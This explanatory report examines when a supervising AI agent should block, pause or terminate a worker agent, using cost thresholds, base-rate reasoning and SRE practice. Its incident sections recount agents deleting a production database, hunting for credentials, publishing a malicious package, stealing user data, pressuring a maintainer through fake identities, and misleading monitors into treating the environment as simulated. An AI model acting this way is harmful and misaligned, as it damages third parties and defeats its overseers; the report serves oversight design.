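# When a supervising AI agent should be allowed to stop or restrict another agent

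## What supervising agents do, and the ways they can stop a worker

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it act. It runs a command, reads the output, chooses the next command, and continues until the task is finished. A programmer can ask an agent to fix a bug, leave, and come back to a completed change. An agent with that much access can also delete the wrong files, so some organisations now run a second agent or model, called the supervisor, to watch the first, called the worker. The supervisor can block the worker's actions, pause the worker, or shut it down.

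A supervisor usually has to decide whether to step in without proof that something is wrong, with only a pending command or a long silence to go on. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) compared this with the easier job of finding the fault afterwards. They recorded small language models doing back-office work for a simulated online retailer, then showed the recordings step by step to five supervisor models. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund, the supervisor could let the action go ahead or replace it. It could replace only one action per run, and it did not know how the run would end. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best models at repairing a failed run when it could see the whole run, but it was the weakest of the five at live supervision. The workers were making honest mistakes, so the result does not extend to workers that hide what they are doing, which would presumably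 be harder to supervise live.

### Why people hand supervision to software

At first, users supervised coding agents themselves. The agent asked for permission and the user approved or refused, but these requests interrupted users often. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) gives a snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, inside the company. Codex carried out 9,280 of them in a sandbox, a closed-off area where its commands can do only limited damage. Under manual approval, each of the other 720 would have interrupted a user. Instead, a separate agent, Codex Auto-review, reviewed all 720. It denied seven, and Codex found a safer way to continue in four of those cases, which left three interruptions.

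People also can't keep up with an agent that issues commands seconds apart at any hour. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how the vehicle company Nuro runs research agents overnight and has their work ready for review by morning. If such an agent needs a person's approval during the night, it has to stop until someone is awake to give it.

Human reviewers may also pay too little attention. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, but this is weak evidence of inattention because most prompts concern harmless commands. To test attention more directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, which replaced one prompt partway through each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode, Anthropic's automatic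 reviewer, blocked 89% of them. Testers refused about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers worked in a practice environment where they had nothing of their own at risk. A careful engineer on a live system would probably do better than 13.6%, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. The fall from 17% to 5% is harder to attribute to the practice environment, which stayed the same throughout, so it is a stronger argument for having software do the routine monitoring.

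### Stuck workers and harmful workers

A supervising agent might stop a worker either because the worker is no longer making progress, which is a reliability problem, or because it is making progress towards something it should not do, which is a conduct problem.

The simplest sign that a worker is stuck is that it stops sending signals or output. Many systems have each worker send a heartbeat, a regular signal that it is still running, and treat a missing heartbeat as a fault. Others put a timer on the worker's output. Anthropic's release notes (2026) describe two such timers in Claude Code. The first aborts and retries a model's response when it produces nothing for five minutes. The second covers subagents, which are workers that another agent starts for part of a task. A subagent that stalls midway now fails with an error after ten minutes, whereas before it would hang silently.

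A silent worker isn't always stuck, because one composing a long document looks much like one that has hung. Gas Town, a system for running many coding agents together, therefore has an AI agent judge which is happening, according to its design document *Daemon/Boot/Deacon Watchdog Chain*. A stuck worker can also remain active. The supervisor's instructions in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) include a pattern in which a worker repeats the identical failing call three or more times, although a persistent fault never clears on a retry. In the forum thread *Subagents get stuck thinking*, staff at Cursor, a code editor with built-in agents, acknowledged that its subagents can fall into long loops of reasoning and fill their context window, the limited amount of text a model can work with at once, without producing anything useful. They advised stopping such a subagent by hand after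 a few minutes.

A harmful worker passes every one of these checks. Its heartbeat arrives on time and its commands succeed. The evidence against it lies in what a command would do, and in whether the user allowed it. Anthropic, in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gives four reasons why a worker might take a dangerous action:

- It is overeager, and goes further than the user would approve in order to get the task done.
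- It makes an honest mistake about how far an action's effects reach, for example by taking a shared resource for a test copy.
- It falls for a prompt injection, meaning instructions that an attacker has planted in a file or web page the worker reads.
- It is misaligned, and pursues a goal of its own.

In one case from the company's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, matched them against a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine, a possible misreading that a timer would not have caught.

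Preventing harm is also more urgent than stopping a stuck worker. A destructive command can do all its damage in the second it runs, so the supervisor has to judge it beforehand, on whatever evidence exists at that moment. A stuck worker wastes time and money at a fairly steady rate, so the supervisor can usually wait a little and check again, which often shows whether the worker was stuck at all.

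A worker that gets stuck can go on to do something nobody has authorised. In another of the incidents that Anthropic recounts, a worker hit an authentication error partway through its task and, without asking for permission, began searching configuration files and environment variables for other credentials that might work. A supervisor that measured only progress would have counted the search as a recovery.

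### What a supervisor can do to a worker

People use the words for a supervisor's actions loosely, so this report defines five of them. Blocking means refusing a single proposed action before it runs, while the worker carries on and may try something else. Restricting is broader and means limiting what a worker can do while it keeps running, either by blocking an action or by withdrawing a permission such as network access. Pausing means halting a worker but keeping its state so that it can resume. Terminating means ending a worker's session, which loses anything it had not saved. Restarting means terminating a worker and starting it again, from saved state if there is any.

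An operating system can pause a process so that it can resume later, or terminate it for good. *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents* (Metere, 2026) describes a commercial system that does both to jobs that agents launch on supercomputers. The supervisor is a fixed program with no language model in it. Each process in a job runs on a lease, a short-lived permission that the system must keep renewing. When the lease lapses, the supervisor sends a signal that freezes the process, and when a new lease arrives the process continues from the same point. If the hardware reports tampering, a different signal kills the process before it can save its work or clean up. A pause can also cause problems, since a half-written file stays half-written and other programs may be waiting for it.

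Restarting an agent can repair it. In *Wactorz* (2026), a system whose agents run on code written by a language model, only the crashed agent restarts, and it reloads its saved state. If an agent's code does not compile, the system reports it to the user instead, which is sensible because the same code would fail again. *Fluid Structure, Rigid Record* (2026), a design for organisations made up of agents, adds a use for restarts that is specific to language models, which is to discard a confused or contaminated conversation. The replacement agent begins from the last accepted checkpoint, with evidence of the error and a narrower task.

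### The two errors

A supervisor that acts on incomplete evidence will sometimes make one of two errors. The first is a false stop, which means restricting, pausing or terminating a worker that was doing nothing wrong. Anthropic tried a version of its reviewer that could see the worker's commands but none of the user's messages, and it blocked actions the user had plainly asked for. The second error is missed misbehaviour, which means letting harmful conduct continue. Suppose a user says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of changes to shared code). The worker force-pushes, overwriting the code's history, and the supervisor allows it because the user asked for a clean-up. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but accepted a vague remark as consent to that particular action.

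The harm from a false stop depends heavily on which action the supervisor takes. In Anthropic's test on 10,000 real tool calls, the reviewer blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. If each of these errors ended the worker's session, and the errors were independent, a worker that needed 250 reviewed actions to complete its task would finish only about 37% of the time (0.996^250). If the supervisor only blocks the action, the worker usually has to retry just once. Even a small interruption does some harm, so Canale and Soulis deduct five percentage points in their scoring for every intervention, including the ones that rescue a run.

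### Site reliability engineering as a source of evidence

Software was stopping other software on uncertain evidence long before there were AI agents to supervise. Much of the experience comes from site reliability engineering (SRE), the practice of keeping large software services running with as much automation as possible. The term comes from Google, where Ben Treynor Sloss took charge of a team of seven engineers in 2003 and organised it the way a software engineer would. In the *Introduction* to Google's book on SRE, he explains why the response to failures should be automated: "Humans add latency." He wants software to interpret the monitoring data and call a person only when someone needs to act. His colleagues were wary of automation. In the chapter on it in *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), by Murphy, Beyer and colleagues, they call it "a force multiplier, not a panacea" and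 write that thoughtless automation can create as many problems as it solves.

The basic tool is the health check, an automatic test of whether a machine or process is working. *Liveness, Readiness, and Startup Probes* describes how two of these checks work in Kubernetes, a system that runs packaged programs across many machines. If a program fails its liveness check, Kubernetes restarts it. The usual example is a deadlock, in which a program is running but cannot make progress. If a program fails its readiness check, Kubernetes leaves it running but sends it no more requests until it passes. By default, each check runs every ten seconds and allows one second for a reply. Kubernetes acts after three failures in a row.

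Under those defaults, Kubernetes can restart a program on thin evidence. A busy program that takes a second and a half to reply fails the check just as a deadlocked one does, and after roughly half a minute Kubernetes would restart it, while demand is high. The Kubernetes documentation warns that each restart under heavy load pushes more work onto the remaining copies of the program. If the check itself breaks down, the result is "unknown", and Kubernetes takes no action except to check again.

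SRE is useful to people writing rules for AI supervisors because of its records. Google's engineers write a postmortem for every significant incident, a detailed account of what happened and why. They don't assign blame, which makes it easier to be frank about an automatic system that did the wrong thing. Google's *Preface* to the same book explains that the company also published its methods so that other organisations could use them. AI supervisors have a much shorter record, as OpenAI released Auto-review only in April 2026.

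The comparison is imperfect because servers do not pursue goals. When a filter refuses a server's request, the server returns an error and does not look for another way through, but a worker might. Trębacz and colleagues point out that training a worker to complete tasks creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as another obstacle. Their system therefore ends a run after repeated denials, and they monitor for workers that try to game the reviewer.

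Restarting a server also loses less work than restarting an agent. Operators of a large service usually run many interchangeable copies of each program, so restarting one loses a few requests and causes a short delay. An agent deep in a task keeps everything it has read, tried and ruled out in a single conversation, and it may be halfway through a change that makes no sense unfinished. The failed back-office runs that Canale and Soulis used for diagnosis averaged 66 steps, and a restart near the end of one, with nothing saved, loses nearly all of that work.

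The SRE records should therefore be most applicable to stuck workers and to the effects of too many automatic stops at once or too often, which depend little on why the supervisor ordered the stop. They are of little use for deciding whether a user consented to a force-push, so evidence on that has to come from AI supervisors themselves.

Whoever sets up supervisors has to decide which actions each one may take, on what evidence, and within what limits. A program that receives only heartbeats might reasonably restart a worker after fifteen minutes without one, provided the worker's progress is saved and the program restarts one worker at a time. It should not withdraw a worker's credentials for misconduct, since heartbeats carry no information about conduct. A model that reads every command could block one on fairly modest suspicion, but it should need much stronger evidence to end a session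 with six hours of unsaved work.

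## What misbehaviour costs when nobody stops it

Stopping a worker can only prevent harm that has not happened yet. To judge how serious missed misbehaviour is, whoever writes a rule therefore needs to know how much harm the worker did, how quickly, how long it took anyone to notice, and whether anyone could undo it. Few published accounts cover all of this, though several from 2026 come close.

### Accidents during ordinary work

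Besides the deleted branches, Anthropic gives two other examples from its internal log. One worker uploaded an engineer's GitHub token, a credential for the service that holds the engineer's code, to an internal computing cluster. Another attempted migrations (changes to a database's structure) on a production database, which live services depend on. The deletion and the upload happened, but Anthropic describes the migrations only as an attempt. The deletion was probably the easiest to fix, since developers often have copies of git branches on their own machines. An engineer can cancel a token within minutes, but that doesn't undo any use someone has already made of it.

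Anthropic also describes three actions that auto mode blocked inside the company. In a long session, one worker tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods (a pod is a group of programs that Kubernetes runs together). It had also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. Another worker, after failing to upload a report to an internal drive, tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. In the third case, the user wanted read-only access to billing, and the worker tried to get full administrative control of the cloud account.

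Auto mode stopped all three, so the harm is an estimate. The harm from killing the processes would have depended on how recently the training jobs had saved their progress. The administrative role would have caused no damage until someone misused it.

### A database deleted in nine seconds

Jer Crane founded PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses to handle reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, Crane describes how a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the company's production database in April 2026. The deletion took nine seconds and a single call to Railway, the company's hosting provider.

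According to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”*, the agent had found a mismatch in credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume, using a token that nobody at PocketOS had realised gave that kind of access. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that the backups were lost too because they sat on the same volume as the live data, and that Railway's interface let one call wipe the volume without confirmation. The outage lasted 30 hours, and PocketOS started rebuilding what it could by hand. The Verge reports that the data was eventually recovered.

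Parts of this account may be unreliable, because some of it comes from the agent's own explanation of what it did, which The Verge advises readers to treat sceptically, and because Crane had reason to blame his suppliers. Neither doubt affects the timing much. The deletion took nine seconds, and Kubernetes by default waits ten seconds between health checks. A supervisor checking the worker that often could have found nothing wrong at one check and no database at the next, so only a review of the call before it ran would have helped.

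The nine seconds are also a poor measure of the harm, because most of it came during the following 30 hours, when rental companies had to manage without their booking system. Terminating the agent at the tenth second would not have shortened the outage, but a backup on a separate volume probably would have.

### Test runs that reached real companies

The most detailed timelines come from security tests that went wrong. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and its longer *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) cover four incidents in which Claude models entered the systems of real organisations. Each model's task was to find a hidden piece of data on a fictional company's network. The prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left access open. The incidents comprised seven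 runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, and nobody was monitoring them live.

These workers had instructions to attack something and ran without the safeguards that ship with the released models, so their conduct is a poor guide to how often an ordinary coding agent would do the same. But Anthropic numbered every action, so we can see up to what point stopping the workers would still have helped.

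Claude Mythos 5 reached the internet at action 30. By action 69 it had decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, a public site that supplies most Python software, and it did so at around action 1,400. A supervisor therefore had more than 1,300 actions in which it could have prevented all the harm the package did. Fifteen outside systems installed the package in the hour or so before PyPI's security software removed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages in isolation to inspect them. One system still leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter the company's live database. The model was preparing another package when the session timed out at action 1,881.

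Claude Opus 4.7 left a supervisor much less time to intervene. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the worker spent about 1,800 actions on its assigned target before it found a real company with almost the same name. Twenty-five actions later, it began downloading the email addresses of all the company's users. Within a hundred actions of finding the company, it had also deleted a user account and taken chat histories. A supervisor that checked one action in every hundred could have missed all of this.

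In the third incident, an internal research model began breaking into neighbouring systems at action 772 and stopped by itself at action 1,238, when it recognised a real company's name. But when Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

In the fourth case, from January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable, saw that the task was impossible and tried to abort it. The abort command failed because of another misconfiguration. The worker tried to give up seven more times, but it also looked for other ways in, entered a third party's system, collected credentials and read one person's personal information. The run ended only when the worker had used up its token budget, the amount of text it was allowed to process. Ending the session at the first attempt to abort would have lost no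 useful work. In a related test, Anthropic gave the research model a working way to abandon its task, and it did so every time within four turns of losing its target.

Detecting the incidents took far longer than the harm itself. The earliest of the first three happened in April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, after OpenAI had disclosed an incident, and identified all three the next day. It notified the affected organisations on 27 July. The two it could reach had not detected the activity themselves. Anthropic's first search missed the January incident, which it found in August, about seven months after it happened.

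### A test that staff stopped within an hour

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, noticed its own incident much sooner. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a security challenge, in which workers took 19 unsanctioned actions between 25 and 28 July 2026. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a public open-source project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. On the morning of 28 July, a general security monitor flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, up to three days after the activity began.

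UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs and says they affected real people and organisations. Both can be true, since a maintainer who has to fend off fake accounts loses time even if the attack fails. UK AISI concedes that several attempts came close to succeeding and that their failure depended on people being vigilant.

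One worker left public messages offering to collaborate, along with accounts that later workers found and used. Terminating the first worker would not have removed the messages or the accounts. AISI later had to work with GitHub to clean up what the workers had left behind.

A worker may carry on with an attack even when it can recognise that real people are involved. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the attack in a simulation, editing the worker's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. After about four such edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16 edits, it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it did so in 3 of 25 samples.

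The replays were simulations, and a model that suspected this was right, so the exact rates may not carry over to live systems. The results are still a good reason to assume, when estimating the harm from missed misbehaviour, that the worker will continue until something stops it.

### How much harm is still to come

Let H(t) be the harm a worker has done by time t if nobody intervenes, and let T be the time it would finish. A stop that takes effect at time t can prevent at most H(T) − H(t) of harm.

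For a worker caught in a loop, H rises at a steady rate. Suppose the worker spends $20 an hour on computing and gets stuck at 10 p.m., and nobody arrives until 8 a.m. If nothing stops it, it wastes $200. A supervisor that stops it after half an hour saves $190, and waiting another five minutes to make sure it is stuck would reduce that saving by less than $2.

With a destructive command, H is zero until the command runs and then jumps almost to its full value. In the intrusions, H rose in steps. Stopping Mythos 5 at action 1,000 would have prevented the first package and the break-in that followed, but stopping it at action 1,600 would have prevented only any harm the second package might have caused.

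The formula gives an upper limit because some harm continues after a supervisor stops the worker. If a supervisor had terminated Mythos 5 a minute after it published the package, the package would have stayed online and other systems would have kept installing it. To limit that damage, somebody also has to withdraw the package and cancel any stolen credentials.

### What it takes to undo the harm

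Reversibility is a matter of degree, and a practical measure is the cost of recovery plus the value of whatever is permanently lost. PocketOS recovered its data, but its customers could not recover the 30 hours they had lost. Anthropic uses a similar idea to grade harm from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0 because the user can reverse it and nobody else is affected. Deleting rows from a production database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10.

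It makes sense for a leak to score above a deletion, because deleted data can be restored if a copy exists elsewhere, while outsiders can't be made to forget what they have read. The table sorts the main cases by how soon the harm occurs after the worker starts the action. Anthropic gives no durations for the entries in its log, but a deletion or an upload takes effect almost as soon as it runs.

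| Harm | Outcome | Time to harm | What undoing it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS database and backups deleted | Happened | Nine seconds | 30-hour outage; data eventually recovered |
| Shared branches deleted | Happened | At once | Restoring them from another copy, if there is one |
| Engineer's token uploaded | Happened | At once | Cancelling the token; earlier use stands |
| Processes killed across about 2,000 pods | Averted | At once | Restarting the jobs; unsaved work is lost |
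| Internal report published on a public site | Averted | At once | Deleting the page; copies may survive |
| User data taken from a real company | Happened | About 25 actions | Impossible for data already taken |
| Malicious package published | Happened | Over 1,300 actions | Removal within about an hour; the break-in stands |
| Malicious code added to an open-source project | Averted | Up to three days | Removing the code from every system that had installed it |

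Most of the immediate harms came from ordinary work, while the slow ones came from elaborate attacks. So a supervisor for everyday coding agents probably needs to focus on reviewing commands before they run. Watching for patterns over hundreds of actions is more useful against an agent that has to overcome obstacles before it can cause harm.

The same command can be harmless or seriously harmful, depending on the circumstances. Discarding changes in a code repository does no harm if someone has saved them but can destroy work if not, so auto mode now takes the repository's current state into account when deciding whether to allow such a command. It also checks whether code is going to a public or a private destination. Anthropic lets workers edit files inside the project without review by the classifier, since people can inspect those edits later through version control. An organisation can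 similarly limit the harm from deletions the supervisor misses by keeping backups where its agents cannot delete them.

### How often it happens, and how often monitors catch it

OpenAI has published one of the larger counts of agent misbehaviour. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that its monitor for internal coding agents covered tens of millions of sessions in five months. About 1,000 conversations, fewer than one session in 10,000, triggered alerts of moderate severity, and many of those alerts came from OpenAI's own staff deliberately provoking the agents. No real conversation reached the highest level. The monitor flagged everything that employees had separately reported, which is encouraging, though employees can only report what they notice. Because the monitor works after the fact, a fast harm is already complete by the time it raises an alert.

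Rates of misbehaviour vary widely between test environments. Anthropic's first review found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500, while UK AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122, or about 8%. Many of the runs Anthropic reviewed may never have reached the internet, whereas AISI deliberately gave its workers access. AISI's task was also very hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the worker to believe that no permitted solution existed. The base rate therefore depends on the task and the environment as well as the model, so an organisation should be wary of relying on a rate measured elsewhere.

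A rate can also mislead because of how the sessions were chosen. Anthropic graded sessions that its safety pipeline had already flagged, and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rates across all sessions would presumably be much lower.

Monitors miss some dangerous actions. Anthropic assembled 52 that overeager worker agents had attempted in real sessions, and its classifier let through 17% of them, or about nine. With so few examples, the true rate could be considerably higher or lower.

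Anthropic also ran its monitors over the transcripts of the first three break-ins. Auto mode would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's, possibly because that attack closely resembled the assigned exercise. A separate monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Newer monitors, which look specifically for sandbox escapes and block actions live, caught the behaviour reliably.

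Public incident lists are a poor source for how often agents misbehave or how much harm they do on average. The OECD's entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), is a machine-written summary, and such lists can include only what somebody has reported. PocketOS's founder was willing to post about the deletion, and the nine seconds it took fit easily in a headline, such as Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. A worker agent that wastes $200 overnight, or deletes a branch that a colleague soon restores, is unlikely to get that kind of attention. The lists also miss harm that the victim never notices.

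The lists can help estimate how bad the worst case could be. Setting the stopping threshold also requires an estimate of the ordinary cost of failing to stop misbehaviour. For that, an organisation would do better to keep its own log of every incident, including routine ones, with the hours and money it took to put right.

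## Deciding how sure the supervisor must be

How much evidence a supervisor needs before it acts depends on how much harm would come from intervening needlessly and from missing real misbehaviour. Once an organisation has estimated both harms, it can use a short calculation to find the stopping threshold, which is the probability of misbehaviour above which intervening is worthwhile.

### Turning two costs into a threshold

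Let p be the probability that the worker is misbehaving, given everything the supervisor has seen. Let L be the loss from a false stop, and let H be the harm that a justified stop averts. A stop then averts H with probability p and causes the loss L with probability 1 − p. It is worthwhile on average when

pH > (1 − p)L, or equivalently p > L/(L + H).

If the two costs are equal, the supervisor should be more than 50% sure. If H is nine times L, 10% is enough.

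Elkan (2001) derived the general form of this rule, for any decision with two possible errors, in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. Under the rule, it can be right to act on the less likely possibility. For example, a bank may sensibly refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate, because approving a fraudulent one would cost much more than refusing a legitimate one.

Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different starting points. In a well-known dataset on bank loans, refusing a good customer costs 1 and refusing a bad customer costs 0, although the bank has the same amount of money after either refusal. Someone writing a rule for a supervisor could make a similar mistake by counting the good work lost in a false stop but not in a justified one. H should therefore be the harm a justified stop averts minus the value of any good work it loses.

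Each action has its own threshold. Suppose a worker is six hours into a task and has saved nothing. Terminating it by mistake would waste $300 of computing and staff time, while pausing it by mistake would cost $10 in delay. If the worker is misbehaving, it will do $2,000 of damage unless the supervisor acts. Terminating it would prevent all of that damage, but pausing it would prevent only $1,800, because some background jobs it started would keep running.

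| Action | Loss if the worker was innocent | Harm averted if it was not | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | $10 | $1,800 | 0.55% |
| Terminate | $300 | $2,000 | 13% |

Terminating this worker is better than doing nothing above 13%, but the supervisor could also pause it. Compared with pausing, terminating risks an extra $290 to avert an extra $200 of harm, so it is the better choice only above 290/(290 + 200), or about 59%. Between 0.55% and 59%, the supervisor should pause the worker. If a pause averted the full $2,000, terminating would never be worthwhile, however strong the evidence.

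Writing these figures down helps because intuition can be a poor guide. Doctors use the same formula to decide whether to treat a patient who may have tuberculosis. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviews estimates of the threshold. Calculations gave about a 2–3% chance of disease, but most doctors said they would not treat below 20–50%. They possibly give more weight to a death caused by needless treatment than to a death from untreated disease. Engineers might similarly be more reluctant to kill a colleague's job than to let a bad one run.

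### Measuring the effect on real agents

Even a mild intervention can do more damage than it appears to. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict when a worker would fail its task. When the model predicted failure, the system either undid the worker's last action and let it try again, or added a warning. Given one failing and one successful run, the model ranked the failing run as riskier about 94% of the time. Yet on a set of questions that require facts from several documents, undoing actions cut one worker's success rate from 64% to 38% and left another's unchanged.

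The researchers judge a supervisor by two rates. The recovery rate, r, is the share of runs it rescues among those that would otherwise fail. The disruption rate, d, is the share it ruins among those that would otherwise succeed. Intervention raises the overall success rate only if the worker's failure rate without intervention is above d/(r + d). This is the same formula as before, but it uses rates measured over many runs instead of losses estimated for one decision.

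In a pilot using simulated household robotics, r was about 12% and d was about 56%, which gives a threshold of 82%. The worker failed 89% of the time without help, which is above that threshold, so the formula predicted a small gain. In the full test, warnings raised the worker's success rate by 2.8 percentage points.

Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of 50 tasks, each run with and without the supervisor. Such a pilot takes little work, but only about five of the 50 tasks in this one would have succeeded without help, so the disruption rate is estimated from very few cases. The test also counts every failure as equally bad. A supervisor that occasionally saves a production database could be worth having even if it lowers the share of tasks completed.

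### What a flag means when misbehaviour is rare

To use a threshold, the supervisor needs a probability, and a flag from a classifier is not yet one. Bayes' rule supplies the missing step. Let b be the base rate, s the share of harmful actions that the classifier flags, and f the share of harmless actions that it flags. The probability that a flagged action is harmful is then

bs / (bs + (1 − b)f).

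Anthropic has published error rates for the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, which works in two stages. A fast filter allows or flags each action, with instructions to err towards blocking. It flags 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of harmful ones. A slower review then reasons about the flagged actions and releases those it judges acceptable. After both stages, the system blocks 0.4% of harmless actions and misses 17% of harmful ones.

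The false-positive rates and the miss rates come from different sets of actions, so combining them gives only an illustration. The miss rate may also be too low for harder cases, since *Measuring the Permission Gate* reports a higher one on deliberately ambiguous tasks.

Suppose the classifier reviews 100,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful. It will block about 83 of the harmful actions and about 400 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so only about 17% of the actions it blocks are harmful. If just ten of the 100,000 actions are harmful, it will block about eight of them and again about 400 harmless ones, so about 2% of the actions it blocks are harmful.

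| Share of actions that are harmful | Flags that are right after the fast filter | Flags that are right after both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 68% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.1% | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 2% |

In the earlier example, if a flag is 17% likely to be right, terminating the worker is better than doing nothing, but pausing it is better still. If a flag is 2% likely to be right, only pausing is justified. The same classifier can produce both figures at different base rates, so deciding what its flags should trigger requires an estimate of the base rate.

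Reducing false positives improves the reliability of flags more than reducing misses does. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, eliminating misses would raise the share of correct flags from 17% to only 20%, while cutting the false-positive rate by 90% would raise it to about 68%. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* reached the same conclusion about software that watches for hackers, whose usefulness depends mainly on its false alarm rate.

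False flags also accumulate. With a 0.4% error rate and independent errors, a worker with 200 reviewed actions has about a 55% chance of at least one false flag. Real sessions may have fewer reviewed actions. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions include a denial at Gusto, a payroll company that uses auto mode. At the same error rate, false flags alone would produce that figure in sessions of about 26 reviewed actions.

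Some supervisors report a probability instead of a yes or no, but that number also depends on a base rate. Elkan shows how to convert a probability that is correct for one base rate into one that is correct for another. Suppose a supervisor was trained on examples of which half were harmful, and it gives an action a 90% chance of being harmful. If only 1 in 1,000 actions is harmful where the supervisor now works, the correct probability is about 0.9%. The conversion assumes that harmful actions look the same there as they did in training, and that harmless actions do too.

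The reported probability may be wrong even at the original base rate. The failure predictor that Vasudev and colleagues built was overconfident, and for one worker its probabilities were off by about 36 percentage points on average. A standard correction reduced the average error to 15 points. Before comparing a score with a threshold, an organisation should therefore check how often actions with that score were harmful.

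### When to look again before acting

The threshold formula assumes that the supervisor must decide now. Often the supervisor can wait for more evidence, which prevents some false stops but allows any harm the worker may do in the meantime.

Suppose a supervisor is 50% sure that a silent worker is stuck, and terminating a healthy one would lose $300. If a stuck worker wastes $20 an hour, as in the earlier example, waiting another five minutes costs about 83 cents on average. If a healthy worker has a 50% chance of producing some output in that time, waiting prevents half of the false stops and saves $75 on average, so the supervisor should wait.

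The supervisor should hold a destructive command until the second look is finished, since holding it causes only a delay. Auto mode does this by finishing both stages before the action runs.

Medicine has a formula for when a further test is worth doing. De Rooij and colleagues describe two thresholds, which the doctors Pauker and Kassirer introduced. Below the lower threshold, even a positive result would not justify treatment, and above the upper one, even a negative result would not rule it out. A test is useful only between them. For a supervisor, let s be the share of harmful cases that the second look confirms and f the share of harmless cases that it wrongly confirms. The two thresholds are

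fL / (fL + sH) and (1 − f)L / ((1 − f)L + (1 − s)H).

According to Anthropic's figures, the slower review confirms about 89% of the harmful actions that reach it and 4.7% of the harmless ones. If a supervisor had to choose between terminating the worker in the example and doing nothing, the review would be worthwhile only when the probability that the action is harmful is between about 0.8% and 56%. If 1 in 1,000 actions is harmful, an action flagged by the fast filter has a 1.1% chance of being harmful, so the review is worthwhile. If 1 in 10,000 is harmful, that chance is only 0.1%, and even a confirmed flag would be too weak to justify terminating the worker.

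These thresholds assume that the second look takes no extra time or computation. The more it takes, the narrower the range in which it is worthwhile. Auto mode limits the extra computation by giving both stages the same input apart from the final instruction, so the review can reuse most of the first stage's work. But this also means the review has no new facts to work with.

The review also releases some harmful actions. Among 100,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful, it releases about 8,090 harmless actions and about ten harmful ones that the filter had flagged. The review is worthwhile unless a missed harmful action costs more than about 780 times as much as a false block. If a false block costs only a ten-cent retry, the review stops being worthwhile when a missed harmful action costs more than about $78, and deleting a production database costs far more.

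Dropping the review for this reason would expose a worker to about 17 false blocks in 200 actions. Besides forcing retries, frequent blocks may lead users to switch the supervisor off. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions in Claude Code already started in a mode that skips permission checks. A better option is to treat the most harmful actions separately. Auto mode now has a category of "hard denies", which the classifier should never approve, such as sending secrets to an outside service. A user who wants such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

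A supervisor can also wait after an alarm to see whether more follow. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* calculates how long to wait before acting on a sign of intrusion when few users are hackers. The best rule was hard to put into practice, but in simulations a simpler version outperformed several common policies, including acting after a fixed number of alarms, as the three-failure rule in Kubernetes does.

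### Adding up evidence over many looks

A supervisor that checks a worker repeatedly needs a way to combine the results. The standard method is the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s for quality control in factories. After each observation, the supervisor uses the test to either reach a verdict or decide to make another observation. The two-stage classifier applies the same idea with at most two observations.

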